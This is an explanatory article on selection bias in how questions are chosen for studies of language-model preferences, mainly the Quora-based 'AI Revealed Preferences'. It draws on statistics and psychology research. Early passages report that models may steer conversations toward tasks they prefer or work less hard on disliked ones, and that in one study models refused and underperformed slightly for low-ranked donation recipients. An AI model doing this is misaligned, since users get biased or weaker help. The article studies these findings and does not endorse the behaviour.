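# Selection bias in the questions used to study AI preferences

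## What is an AI preference study, and what is selection bias?

An AI preference study is an experiment that measures what a language model tends to choose. Researchers show the model pairs of options, such as two questions it could answer, and record which one it picks. They build a ranking from a few hundred of these choices, and may report that a model would rather explain a concept than give relationship advice. There are usually far more candidate questions than anyone could test, so researchers first narrow them down, often with the help of other language models. If the model prefers the questions they keep to the ones they discard, or the reverse, the results will be skewed, an error statisticians call selection bias.

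*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for measuring AI preferences. First, a deployed model that prefers some tasks may steer conversations toward them or work less hard on others. Second, preferences matter for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. A model's preferences may clash with its user's, and if they are unstable, an adversary could lead the model through a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that leave it worse off overall. Third, preferences are relevant to AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral weight. Anthropic, for example, reports task preferences in the welfare chapter of the system card, or technical report, that it published with Claude Mythos Preview.

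It is less clear how much a model's preferences affect its actual work. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured five models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, then had the same models advise a user on where to donate in separate conversations. The advice closely followed the preferences, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, and the models refused more often when they ranked the recipients low. To test effort, the researchers gave the models reading questions where a correct answer would earn money for a recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The researchers found no effect on longer agentic tasks.

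Studying AI preferences doesn't require a view on whether models have feelings. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on experience or moral status. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman writes that AIs have no innate preferences or underlying motivations. Someone who agrees with him can still accept Wang and colleagues' numbers as a description of behaviour.

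### One forced-choice trial

Suppose an experimenter wants to compare two questions. Question A is "Why does bread rise?" and question B is "Should I tell my friend that her husband flirts with me?" The experimenter puts both into a fixed prompt. Wang and colleagues tell the model to read the two questions carefully and "pick the one you'd prefer to answer", to write A or B on the first line, and then to give its answer. If the model writes A and then explains how yeast works, the experimenter records a win for question A and a loss for question B. This is called a forced choice because the instructions don't allow the model to answer "either" or "neither".

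If the trial ended when the model gave its letter, it would measure a stated preference, because nothing would follow from the answer. Researchers infer a revealed preference from a choice the model then carries out. Wang and colleagues compare their design to economics experiments in which people receive what they pick and so have a reason to pick honestly. The analogy is loose, since the stake for the model is the work itself, and whether work is a burden to a model is an open question. But the model's choice does have a consequence, unlike a survey answer.

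Some researchers use "revealed" more loosely. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to choices in written moral dilemmas, where the model picks an action inside a story and never has to perform it. Wang and colleagues reject that usage when they discuss an earlier experiment with runaway trolleys, because the case was hypothetical.

Forced choice also hides neutral and conditional answers by turning them into an A or a B. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan and colleagues asked 24 models to compare pairs of abstract values and let them reply "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of those replies in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. So when a model in a forced-choice study picks a question about half the time, it may be indifferent or have reasons for both choices, and the letters alone don't show which.

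### From choices to scores

A list of wins and losses is hard to read, so researchers usually summarise it with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise choices into one score per option. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the model is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

where Ri and Rj are the scores of options i and j. Chess players compete against each other for their ratings, and on AI leaderboards such as those in *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) the competitors are language models with people as the judges. In a preference study the questions compete and the language model is the judge.

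If the bread question has a score of 150 and the friend question has a score of −100, then Rj − Ri is −250, and dividing by 400 gives −0.625. Ten to that power is about 0.237. Adding 1 and taking the reciprocal gives about 0.81, so the model should pick the bread question in 81% of trials. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or 91%, and a lead of 600 gives 97%. Wang and colleagues typically find a spread of more than 600 points between a model's most and least preferred types of question. In practice, researchers know the choices and use a computer to search for the scores that make those choices most probable.

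Only differences between scores are meaningful, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) notes when explaining how to convert Bradley–Terry scores to Elo by multiplying by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adding any constant. Adding 50 points to every question's score would leave every predicted probability unchanged, so the zero point has to be set some other way. Wang and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to their fit, and as a side effect the scores average zero. A negative score then means that the model picks a question less readily than the average question in the same study. If the other questions were replaced with less attractive ones, the score could become positive with no change in the model, which is one reason the source of the questions matters.

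Giving each option a single score is also a simplification. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models compare items in every possible pair and found cycles that no single ranking can produce, even a noisy one. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. Their preferred explanation is that a model's choices mix several consistent rankings. If so, an Elo score is an average over those rankings. It can still be a fair summary of how often a model picks something, which is enough to calculate the effect of selection bias.

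### The other "selection bias"

Many papers on language models use "selection bias" in a different sense, to mean a model's tendency to favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8% on 1,000 multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were split evenly among A, B, C and D. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) still uses the term this way, and applies it to choices between two options as well.

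This habit affects preference studies. Wang and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.3 70B gives the first question in a pair an advantage of 483 Elo points, which means it would choose the first of two equally attractive questions about 94% of the time. Reasoning before answering seems to reduce the bias, at least in newer models. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that asking GPT-3.5 to think step by step helped little, but *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a marked reduction for almost all the models it covers. Wang and colleagues likewise find an average position effect of 94 Elo points in models that reason and 230 in models that do not.

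A good remedy for this problem is to randomise which question comes first and estimate the position effect along with the scores, as Wang and colleagues do. It does not correct selection bias in the statistical sense, because that arises before the model sees any pairs. From here on, "selection bias" has only the statistical meaning, and "position bias" refers to the habit.

### Stimulus, corpus and target population

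A stimulus is one question or task that the model sees. The corpus is the collection from which the researchers draw their stimuli. *AI Revealed Preferences* used a public release of more than half a million questions from the website Quora. The target population is the set of questions about which the researchers want to draw conclusions, and they can easily leave it unstated. It might be the corpus itself, everything people ask on Quora, or whatever people ask chatbots. The last is probably closest to what a reader has in mind on hearing that models dislike giving relationship advice.

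Questions can go missing at two points, because the corpus may be a poor match for the target population and the stimuli may be a poor match for the corpus. The textbook chapter *Bias in selecting samples* illustrates the first mismatch with a survey of how long Australians run their air conditioning in summer. The surveyors sample only people from Queensland and the Northern Territory, so however carefully they choose them, they learn only about those two places. The same problem arises when the corpus is Quora questions and the target population is chatbot requests, and choosing carefully among the Quora questions doesn't fix it.

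The second mismatch is easier to study because researchers have the whole corpus and can, in principle, compare the questions they kept with those they threw away. Each question in the corpus has an inclusion probability, the chance that it ends up in the study. The selected questions would be a fair sample if these probabilities were equal, but filters and human choices make them unequal.

### When filtering biases an average

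Let Y be the quantity of interest for a question, say the probability that the model picks it over some fixed rival. Let S equal 1 if the question enters the study and 0 if it does not. With the corpus as the target population, the selection bias in the average of Y is

E[Y | S=1] − E[Y] = Cov(S,Y) / P(S=1)

The left side is the average of Y over the selected questions minus its average over all questions. On the right, the covariance measures whether selected questions tend to have higher or lower values of Y than the rest, and the denominator is the share of questions selected. The identity follows from writing the average of Y among selected questions as E[SY]/P(S=1). Subtracting E[Y] gives (E[SY] − E[Y]·P(S=1))/P(S=1), and since P(S=1) = E[S], the numerator is by definition the covariance of S and Y. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, stresses that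 the identity is exact and needs no assumptions about how the sample was selected.

Filtering biases an average only if what the filter removes is related to what the study measures. Removing even a small part of a corpus can therefore shift the average, while removing most of it may not.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 questions, half of them clear and half unclear. Against a fixed alternative, a model picks a clear question 70% of the time and an unclear one 50% of the time, so the corpus average is 60%. A filter then keeps 90% of the clear questions and 50% of the unclear ones, which leaves 450 clear and 250 unclear. The average over these 700 is (450 × 70% + 250 × 50%)/700, or 62.9%, so the bias is 2.9 percentage points. The formula gives the same bias, since E[SY] is 0.44, E[S]·E[Y] is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the difference of 0.02 divided by 0.7 is 0.029.

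| Share of clear questions kept | Share of unclear questions kept | Model's pick rate, clear / unclear | Corpus average | Filtered average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 70% / 50% | 60% | 62.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% / 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% | 60% / 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% / 50% | 60% | 57.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 70% / 50% | 60% | 70% |

All but the last of these filters discard 300 questions. The bias is zero in the second row because the filter doesn't depend on clarity, and in the third because the model's picks don't. The bias can also be downward, as in the fourth row. Even removing every unclear question moves the average by only ten percentage points, because the model's pick rates for clear and unclear questions were only 20 percentage points apart. A pick rate of 60% corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points over the rival, and 62.9% to about 91. A shift of about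 20 Elo points is small compared with a spread of 600, though it could reorder two types of question with similar scores.

More data does not reduce this bias. The expected bias is still 2.9 points if the researchers draw 200 questions at random from the 700 that passed the filter, or if they run the same filter over a corpus ten times as large. The larger corpus only narrows the error bars around the wrong number. Meng estimates that in surveys for the 2016 US presidential election, whether a person's answer entered the data had a correlation of only about −0.005 with whether that person voted for Donald Trump, so Trump voters were very slightly under-represented. That was enough to make a sample of 2.3 million people about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

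The fixed rival in this example is artificial. In a real study, the rival has usually passed the same filter, and researchers mostly report the gap between two types of question. A filter that raises the average scores of both troubleshooting and relationship advice by 20 points doesn't change the gap between them. But if it raises troubleshooting by 20 points and relationship advice by 50, perhaps because it removed more of the relationship questions for being unclear, a 300-point gap in favour of troubleshooting shrinks to 270.

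## How did "AI Revealed Preferences" choose its questions?

Wang and colleagues started with 537,360 questions from Quora and tested models on 180 of them, or about one in 3,000. They then added 20 questions that a language model had written. A person made some of the choices in this process, and a language model made others.

| Stage | Questions left | Who or what made the choice |
|---|---|---|
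| Break up Quora's public release of question pairs | 537,360 | Quora, when it compiled the release |
| Take candidates for labelling | 40,000 | Unknown |
| Remove poor and harmful questions | 34,405 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Pick 20 questions of each of nine types | 180 | A person, using types that Gemini had assigned |
| Add "leisure" questions | 200 | Llama 3.3 70B wrote the candidates; unknown who or what picked the 20 |

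### The corpus before anyone filtered it

Quora compiled the release to help researchers build software that detects duplicate questions, so the data come in pairs of questions, each labelled as duplicate or not. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (2019) reports 404,290 pairs and 537,933 distinct questions, with 37% of the pairs labelled as duplicates. Wang and colleagues split up the pairs and kept one copy of each text. Their total is 573 lower than the 2019 count of distinct questions, perhaps because some questions have identical wording but different IDs.

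Keeping one copy of each text removes exact duplicates but not rewordings. Quora's example of a duplicate is a pair of questions about which US state has the most people. Both can appear in the corpus as separate entries, so a question phrased in ten ways has ten chances to enter the study.

Quora also warned that the release does not represent the questions people ask on its site. Its first sample contained far too many duplicates, so it added pairs that were not duplicates, including "related questions" on similar topics. It also removed some questions, such as those with extremely long background text. Both steps probably favour short, general questions that many people ask. Questions that need three paragraphs to explain a problem in a marriage are less likely to appear, so the relationship questions may be more generic than the ones people bring to Quora or to a chatbot. The release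 dates from 2017, so every real question in the study is at least nine years old.

### From 40,000 candidates to 180 questions

Wang and colleagues labelled only 40,000 of the 537,360 questions, and they don't explain how they chose them. This step removed 93% of the corpus, more than any filter did. A random draw would have kept the mix of question types almost unchanged. For example, a type that makes up 1% of the corpus would supply about 400 of the 40,000 questions, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 40. Taking the first 40,000 rows would work nearly as well if the file is in no particular order. But if they searched for promising questions, the selection bias starts at this step.

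Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, gave each candidate question three labels. The first was one of 28 action types, or kinds of help requested. "Should I tell my friend that her husband flirts with me?" would presumably count as relationship advice. The second was one of 47 themes, such as technology or health, and the third was an effort level of low, medium or high. Gemini was prompted to base the effort level on how much work it would itself need to do to answer the question. It rated 63% of the questions medium, 36% low and less than 1% high.

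The same model then went through the candidates again and discarded 5,595 of them, or 14%, as poor or harmful. That left 34,405.

A human curator picked the final 180 questions by reading candidates one at a time in random order, accepting or rejecting each based on its grammar, its clarity and how niche its subject was, until each of nine action types had at least 20. The nine were concept explanation, troubleshooting, how-to guides, comparisons, factual lookup, hypothetical scenarios, relationship advice, recommendations and ethical judgments. Wang and colleagues don't explain why they chose these nine, or how many of the 34,405 questions belong to them. The other 19 action types were excluded, so the ranking can't show whether models like any of them better than all nine.

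"AI Revealed Preferences" also doesn't report how many questions the curator rejected, or whether a second person checked the decisions. The number of rejections could be large. Suppose one of the nine types makes up 1% of the pool and the curator accepts half the questions of that type. Finding 20 acceptable ones would take about 4,000 questions. Those 4,000 would include about 400 questions of a type that makes up 10% of the pool, and the curator would either have accepted about 200 of them or have stopped considering the type after the first 20. If the curator accepted 200, someone must have cut them down to 20, and the paper contains no rule for doing so.

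There is some evidence that the final set has a smaller share of low-effort questions than the candidates did. In a pilot for a later analysis, nine models labelled the 200 final questions, rating 81% as medium effort and 11 questions as high. That leaves about 27 at low, or 14%, whereas Gemini had rated 36% of the candidates as low. Even if none of the 20 leisure questions was low-effort, the low-effort share of the 180 real ones would be only 15%. Part of the gap may be due to the use of different models for labelling. Taking equal numbers of each type would also change the mix, with or without a curator.

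Wang and colleagues used a simpler method for their experiment on occupational tasks. They randomly shuffled the tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of 220 pieces of professional work in nine industry sectors, and kept the first 20 in each sector. This method also gives every category the same number of items, but the selection doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of individual tasks.

### Writing the leisure questions

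The tenth category is "leisure", which Wang and colleagues define by what models write when they are free to choose. They asked each of their 20 models 20 times to write on any topic, and collected 400 essays. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, labelled 336 of the essays "contemplative", and the most common topics were memory and attention.

The researchers then gave Llama the essays one at a time and asked for a Quora question that could plausibly lead to similar writing. One essay describes fungi as a fascinating and overlooked kingdom of life. Llama turned it into a question about what makes fungi so special that scientists are only now discovering "all this cool stuff" about them.

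Much of the prompt was meant to make the questions look human. It included eight real Quora questions as examples, picked at random from a bank of 20, and banned semicolons and anything that sounded like an essay assignment. It also set a random style for each question, with grammar from perfect to casual and sometimes no capital letters, as in the fungi question. But the curator rejected real questions for bad grammar, so the real questions may be tidier than the leisure ones. Since the models in this study prefer well-written questions, this difference should bias the results against leisure questions.

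With one question per essay, there would have been 400 candidates for 20 places. Wang and colleagues don't say how they chose. One question from each model would give the right number, but that is a guess. The choice matters because the essays varied, and 20 questions about memory and silence would test something different from 20 about fungi and other natural history. If someone picked the questions that best fitted their own idea of leisure, the category would be more uniform than the models' free writing, and perhaps more attractive to the models. Wang and colleagues also don't mention putting these questions through the quality filter, the harmfulness filter or the curator's review.

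The leisure category is also defined differently from the other nine. Gemini sorted the real questions by the kind of help requested, but the leisure questions are grouped by where they came from. If the fungi question had appeared on Quora, Gemini might well have labelled it concept explanation. When leisure beats concept explanation, the cause could be the subject matter or some trace of the language model that wrote the leisure question.

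### Which questions compete with each other

Each of the ten categories has questions numbered 1 to 20, and each question is paired only with the same-numbered questions in the other nine categories. Troubleshooting question 3 is paired with relationship question 3, for example, but not with relationship question 4. The ten categories can be paired in 45 ways, with 20 question pairs for each, which gives 900 pairs. Pairing every question with every question from the other categories would give 18,000, so the design uses 5% of the possible pairs. Each of the 20 models, which come from ten providers and range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, was given all 900 pairs.

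This is a reasonable way to compare categories, because each one appears in 180 comparisons, 20 against each of the others.

This method is weaker for comparing individual questions, because the 200 questions fall into 20 groups of ten, and questions from different groups are never compared. The choices therefore contain no information about how one group compares with another. Only the penalty on large scores puts the groups on a common scale, by making each group's average zero. If every question in group 7 were fascinating and every question in group 12 dull, the two groups would still have the same average score. Wang and colleagues recognise the problem and measure the consistency and strength of preferences only within groups. They don't report how they numbered the questions, which determines which questions are compared with each other.

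The trials never pair two questions of the same type, so they also can't directly test whether a model would pick a clear troubleshooting question over an unclear one. Each category's score is based on just 20 questions. Replacing one of them with a question that scores 400 Elo points lower would reduce the category's average by about 20 points, roughly the effect of the filter in the earlier worked example.

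### The 514 questions in the feature analysis

Wang and colleagues ran a second analysis to find out which features of a question attract models, whatever its type. Here they don't give each question a free score of its own. They treat the score as a sum,

R = β₁ + β₂ + … + β₁₅

where each β is the contribution of one feature, such as how well written the question is or how unwelcome an honest answer would be. A feature has several levels, for example low, medium and high, and the first level serves as a reference point that contributes zero. The 15 features have 48 levels between them, which leaves 33 contributions to estimate. If two questions differ only in that one is personal and the other impersonal, the difference between their scores is the estimated effect of personal stakes.

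To estimate these effects, the researchers needed questions at every level of every feature, and the original 200 didn't include enough. They expanded the pool to 875 by adding 415 real questions that a language model selected from the 34,405 and 260 synthetic questions meant to cover rare features. They then dropped every question that never appeared in a comparison, which left 514.

The final question set seems to include none of the 260 synthetic questions. Wang and colleagues describe the set they released as 494 questions from Quora and the 20 leisure questions, which already add up to 514. Subtracting the original 180 from the 494 shows that they used 314 of the 415 extra real questions. They don't explain why the synthetic questions are missing, and someone who read only the description of the pool could easily assume they were included. The analysis therefore depends on real questions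 for its rare features, and some levels may have as few as 25 examples, the minimum the researchers set.

A language model made the final selection for 314 of the 514 questions, or 61%. Wang and colleagues don't name the model or give its instructions. If it was instructed to find questions with particular features, it would tend to pick ones where those features are obvious to a language model, so borderline cases would be rarer than they are on Quora.

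The hand-picked questions also affected which features the researchers could study. They started with 22 features and dropped seven based on the pilot, which used the original 200 questions. Five largely repeated information in other features. The other two, theme and effort level, had too few examples at some levels. The 200 questions covered 44 of the 47 themes, but no theme had more than 18 questions, and only 11 questions counted as high-effort. High-effort questions were also rare among the candidates, so the curator's choices don't fully explain the shortage. But a deliberate search through all 40,000 candidates might have found the 25 high-effort questions needed to test whether models avoid questions they consider hard.

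All 20 models labelled the 514 questions, and their agreement gives some idea of how far to trust a single model's judgement. Wang and colleagues measure it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when labellers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The average was 0.57. Agreement was high (0.82) on whether a question is specific to one culture and lowest (0.30) on whether a question is ambiguous. A model and a human reader had removed unclear questions, and the low agreement on ambiguity suggests that a different model might have removed different ones. However, the removal may itself have lowered the agreement, since it would have left mostly clear questions, with only borderline cases to disagree about.

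### Limitations and released data

The limitations section of *AI Revealed Preferences* doesn't discuss how the researchers selected the Quora questions. It covers labelling, the use of English only, the chance that models recognised they were in a test, the lack of base models and human baselines for comparison, the use of output length as a measure of effort, and the cap on the length of agentic sessions. The closest point is a warning that a preference could come from some feature that happens to correlate with a label, which is one way selection could distort the results.

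The released question set contains only the 514 questions that models compared. The accompanying code includes scripts for labelling and cleaning the Quora text, so other researchers could rerun those steps to see what a model discards, but that wouldn't show them which questions the curator rejected.

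## How can picking questions by hand change a result?

The curator who made the final choice of Quora questions for Wang and colleagues read them in random order and rejected any that seemed ungrammatical, unclear or highly niche. A procedure like this can affect the results even if nobody cheats. Psychologists have argued about this problem since the 1940s and have good evidence that hand-picked questions can produce an effect that nearly disappears when researchers draw questions at random.

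### What random order prevents

A curator who sees questions one at a time in random order can only accept or reject each one, not search for favourites. Given a searchable list, someone filling the concept explanation category might type in "black hole" or "evolution" and take the first few good results. Random order also spreads the effects of fatigue across question types. If the curator read all the troubleshooting questions in the morning and all the relationship questions in the evening, they might read the relationship questions less carefully.

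But the curator can still reject as many questions as they like. Within a category, a question's chance of being included is roughly proportional to the probability that the curator would accept it, so the 20 questions are a random sample of the questions this curator would accept. These may be quite unlike the category as a whole. A curator who accepts nine questions in ten can do little to change a category, but one who accepts one in 20 could fill it with almost any kind of question by waiting for enough of them to turn up.

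The rejection criteria leave a lot to judgement. Two people would probably agree on most grammatical errors, but "highly niche" is vaguer, and it applies to some types of question more than others. Troubleshooting questions are usually about something particular, such as one model of phone or one error message, so a question about a rare printer fault is niche but also typical of its category. A typical concept question, such as "What is inflation?", is general. Even a consistent curator may therefore change the troubleshooting category more than the concept category.

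An inconsistent curator can make a model appear to prefer one category when it doesn't. Suppose a model likes troubleshooting and relationship questions equally. In both categories half the questions are clear, and the model picks clear questions 70% of the time and unclear ones 50%, as in the earlier example. The curator accepts 90% of the clear questions in both categories, but accepts 10% of the unclear troubleshooting questions and 50% of the unclear relationship questions, perhaps because people often ramble about their relationships and the curator gets used to it. Clear questions now make up 90% of the accepted troubleshooting questions and 64% of the accepted relationship questions. The model's pick rates become 68% and 63%, a gap of about 40 Elo points in favour of troubleshooting.

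Needing 20 questions in every category could also make the curator inconsistent. Common categories fill up early, and the curator then has to keep reading to fill the rare ones. After a few thousand questions, a curator who has accepted 17 ethical judgments and needs three more may accept a slightly clumsy one that they would have rejected earlier.

### When the person choosing has a hunch

A curator may also have a hunch about what the models will choose. Anyone who uses chatbots a lot probably has some idea of which questions get enthusiastic answers. Wang and colleagues don't mention any step to keep the curator unaware of what the study might find.

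Research on word recognition offers a close parallel. In a typical experiment, people see strings of letters and press a button as soon as they know whether each string is a word. To test whether people are faster with words that have many meanings, an experimenter picks one list of words with many meanings and another with few, and tries to match the lists on length and how common the words are. The experimenter usually has many qualifying words to choose from. The psychologist Kenneth Forster showed in 2000 that experimenters have implicit knowledge of what makes people fast or slow at such tasks. They could therefore put the words that people recognize faster on one list while believing that the candidates were equivalent.

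Strickland and Suben (2012), in *Experimenter Philosophy*, directly tested whether an experimenter's hypothesis can affect the results. They randomly gave undergraduate experimenters one of two hypotheses about how people attribute thoughts and feelings to groups, and asked them to write sentences for an experiment on the subject. Online participants then rated how natural the sentences sounded. The ratings tended to favour whichever hypothesis the writers had received. The writers never met the participants, so they must have influenced the ratings through the sentences.

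Someone who picks from existing questions has less freedom than someone who writes new ones, so I expect a smaller effect in the Quora study.

Wang and colleagues also don't state a prediction about the nine question types, so the curator may not have hoped for a particular result. But even without a hypothesis, a curator has tastes and may find a lively question clearer than a dull one.

### Brunswik and representative design

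The psychologist Egon Brunswik accused his colleagues of a double standard. They worried about whether the people in their experiments resembled people in general, but rarely asked whether the objects and situations resembled those outside the laboratory, even though they generalised their findings to both (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004, *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*).

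Brunswik's alternative was representative design. The researcher defines the population of situations that the conclusions should cover, then draws test material from it so that features occur as often, and in the same combinations, as they do in that population. In the early 1940s, he used this approach to study how well people judge size. For four weeks, an experimenter periodically accompanied a student through her day, stopped her at random moments, 180 in all, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, describe one of these moments, when she chose a second-floor window and guessed that it measured three and a half feet. They contrast the study with a 1980s experiment in which Hoffrage, then a student, put his chin on a rest and looked at white squares in a dark box.

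Brunswik preferred random sampling from the defined population. He thought testing the whole population would be even better but was rarely feasible. He thought less of quota samples and similar methods, which he said gave only a "primitive type of coverage of the ecology". The 180 Quora questions are a quota sample, since a person used judgement to pick a fixed number for each category. The randomly drawn occupational tasks in "AI Revealed Preferences" are closer to his ideal.

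Most of Brunswik's contemporaries ignored or rejected the idea, partly because it was so much work. He himself called it a "formidable task in practice" and admitted that his campus study lacked a precisely defined population. Sampling Quora questions is much less work, because researchers already have the corpus in a file and can draw from it at random in seconds. They still have to decide what the corpus should represent.

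Brunswik had no evidence that representative design would change results. Dhami and colleagues looked for such evidence in studies of how people weigh information when making a judgement. Of nine comparisons between representative and unrepresentative material, six showed some difference and three showed none. In one comparison, seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of pigs. They seemed to use nine to eleven pieces of information when judging 64 invented pigs on paper, but fewer than three when judging photographs of eight real ones. Some of that drop may be a statistical artefact, since ratings of eight pigs are too few to reliably show the influence of eleven features.

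### The overconfidence dispute

The best evidence comes from research on overconfidence. In the standard experiment, people answer questions such as "Which city has more inhabitants, Atlanta or Baltimore?" and say how confident they are, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Overconfidence is their average confidence minus the percentage they get right. In the classic results, people are right about 80% of the time when they say they are certain, and about 75% when they say they are 90% confident. For years psychologists treated this overconfidence as a basic flaw in human judgement.

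Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suggested that people might look overconfident because of how the questions were chosen. Someone who doesn't know whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more people may rely on a clue, such as Atlanta having one of the world's busiest airports. Among the fifty largest American cities, this clue gives the right answer about 60% of the time, so a person who relies on it and reports 60% confidence is well calibrated if the city pairs are a random sample. But the clue fails for this pair, because Baltimore was the larger city, and quiz writers like questions with surprising answers. If the clue works for only 40% of the pairs in the quiz, the same person will still report 60% confidence and will look overconfident by 20 percentage points.

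To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew pairs at random from German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Participants got 71.7% right and averaged 70.8% confidence, so there was no overconfidence. On a selected set of general knowledge questions, they got 52.9% right and averaged 66.7% confidence, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. Peter Juslin independently made the same prediction and in 1994 also reported almost no bias with randomly sampled questions.

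Critics pointed out that the random questions were easier. Psychologists already knew that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, with the switch at about 75% correct. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992 that this "hard–easy effect" could explain the whole difference. They found overconfidence when they asked people about American states. People got 68% of the population questions right, 51% of those on voting rates and 49% of those on education. Several studies, including one by Lyle Brenner and colleagues in 1996, also found overconfidence on difficult questions.

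Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, compared 95 sets of results from selected questions with 35 from representative ones. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on selected questions and 72% on representative ones, so overconfidence was 9 points on the selected questions and 1 point on the representative ones. When they compared only hard sets with the same accuracy, about 65%, overconfidence was 10 points in the 29 selected sets and 5 in the 12 representative ones. Difficulty therefore seems to explain only part of the original difference.

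Juslin and colleagues also argued that the hard–easy effect is partly an artefact of the scoring. Confidence can't go below 50%, so people who get only half the answers right can appear overconfident but never underconfident. Accuracy is also part of the overconfidence score, so a run of bad luck lowers accuracy and raises overconfidence. In representative samples from their own laboratory, a ten-point fall in accuracy was associated with about six points more overconfidence. After they corrected for both problems, it was associated with only two points more.

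Their review has weaknesses. The authors were parties to the dispute, about half of the representative sets came from their own laboratory, and they compared separate studies that differed in many ways. They also counted a set as selected whenever the original report didn't describe random sampling from a defined population. This probably reduced the measured difference, since some of those sets may have been close to representative.

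Random sampling doesn't prevent bias if the questions are drawn from the wrong population. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe an experiment in which Austrian students compared randomly drawn American cities. Ten students saw cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants and were slightly underconfident. Another ten saw only cities with more than 400,000 and were overconfident by 12.1 points. The second group recognised more of the cities, which made them more confident, but recognition was a poorer guide to size among large cities.

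| Study | Questions | Correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and colleagues | Random German cities | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues | Selected general knowledge | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 |
| Juslin and colleagues | 35 representative sets | 72% | 73% | 1 |
| Juslin and colleagues | 95 selected sets | 64% | 73% | 9 |
| Hoffrage and Hertwig | Random US cities over 200,000 | 72.3% | 70.7% | −1.6 |
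| Hoffrage and Hertwig | Random US cities over 400,000 | 61.5% | 73.6% | 12.1 |

Like overconfidence, hindsight bias can depend on which questions are used. Hindsight bias is people's tendency to believe, once they know an answer, that they would have got it right. Anders Winman told people the answers to questions about countries and asked what they would have chosen if they hadn't been told. Hoffrage and Hertwig report that 42% of the selected questions produced the bias, compared with 29% of the representative ones. Fourteen of 20 participants showed it on the selected set and three of 20 on the representative set.

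We can't use the sizes of these effects to estimate the bias in studies of AI preferences, because quiz writers pick questions that mislead people, and a curator who rejects bad grammar has no reason to pick questions that mislead models. But well-meaning researchers could still bias a result by selecting questions in ways that seem harmless. That happened in the earlier research, and it took years of argument to work out how much of a famous result was due to the questions.

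### Why 20 questions may not represent a category

A second problem, which remains even if the curator has no bias, is that 20 questions are a small sample of a category. Suppose an experimenter tests whether people read nouns faster than verbs by giving 100 people 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The usual statistical test shows whether the result would hold for another 100 people. It treats the words as fixed, as if they were the only nouns and verbs in the language. The experimenter may then report that people read nouns faster, when only a few of the chosen nouns were easy to read. The psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973.

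The error can be large. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which there was no real effect. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only among people, or only among words, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. A test with an intended rate of 5% would then give a false positive at least half the time. The problem also occurs outside language research. Judd, Westfall and Kenny call it "pervasive but largely ignored" in social psychology, in a paper discussed in *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a post on the blog Psychological Statistics.

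In a preference study, the models correspond to the people and the questions to the words. All 20 models in "AI Revealed Preferences" saw the same 20 relationship questions. If those questions were unusually dreary, every model might rank the category low, and the agreement would look like strong evidence about relationship advice in general. Testing another 20 models on the same questions wouldn't help. The models' rankings of categories agree closely, with a median correlation of 0.79. For individual questions, the median is 0.63. Some of the agreement on questions reflects agreement on categories, but if models also share preferences within a category, the effects of particular questions won't average out across models.

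As a rough example, suppose question scores within a category have a standard deviation of 150 Elo points. The average of 20 randomly chosen questions then has a standard error of 150/√20, or about 34 points, and the gap between two such averages has a standard error of about 47. If two categories have the same average score in the corpus, their sample averages would still differ by more than 47 points in about a third of studies, and by more than 93 points in about one in 20.

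Suppose the researchers consider only the noise in the model's choices, which gives the gap a standard error of 20 points. They call a gap real if it is larger than 1.96 × 20, or about 39 points. The true standard error, from both sources of variation, is about 51 points, so they would report a difference between equally liked categories about 45% of the time instead of 5%. On these assumptions, choosing a different 20 questions could easily reorder neighbouring categories, but would be very unlikely to produce the 600-point spread between top and bottom.

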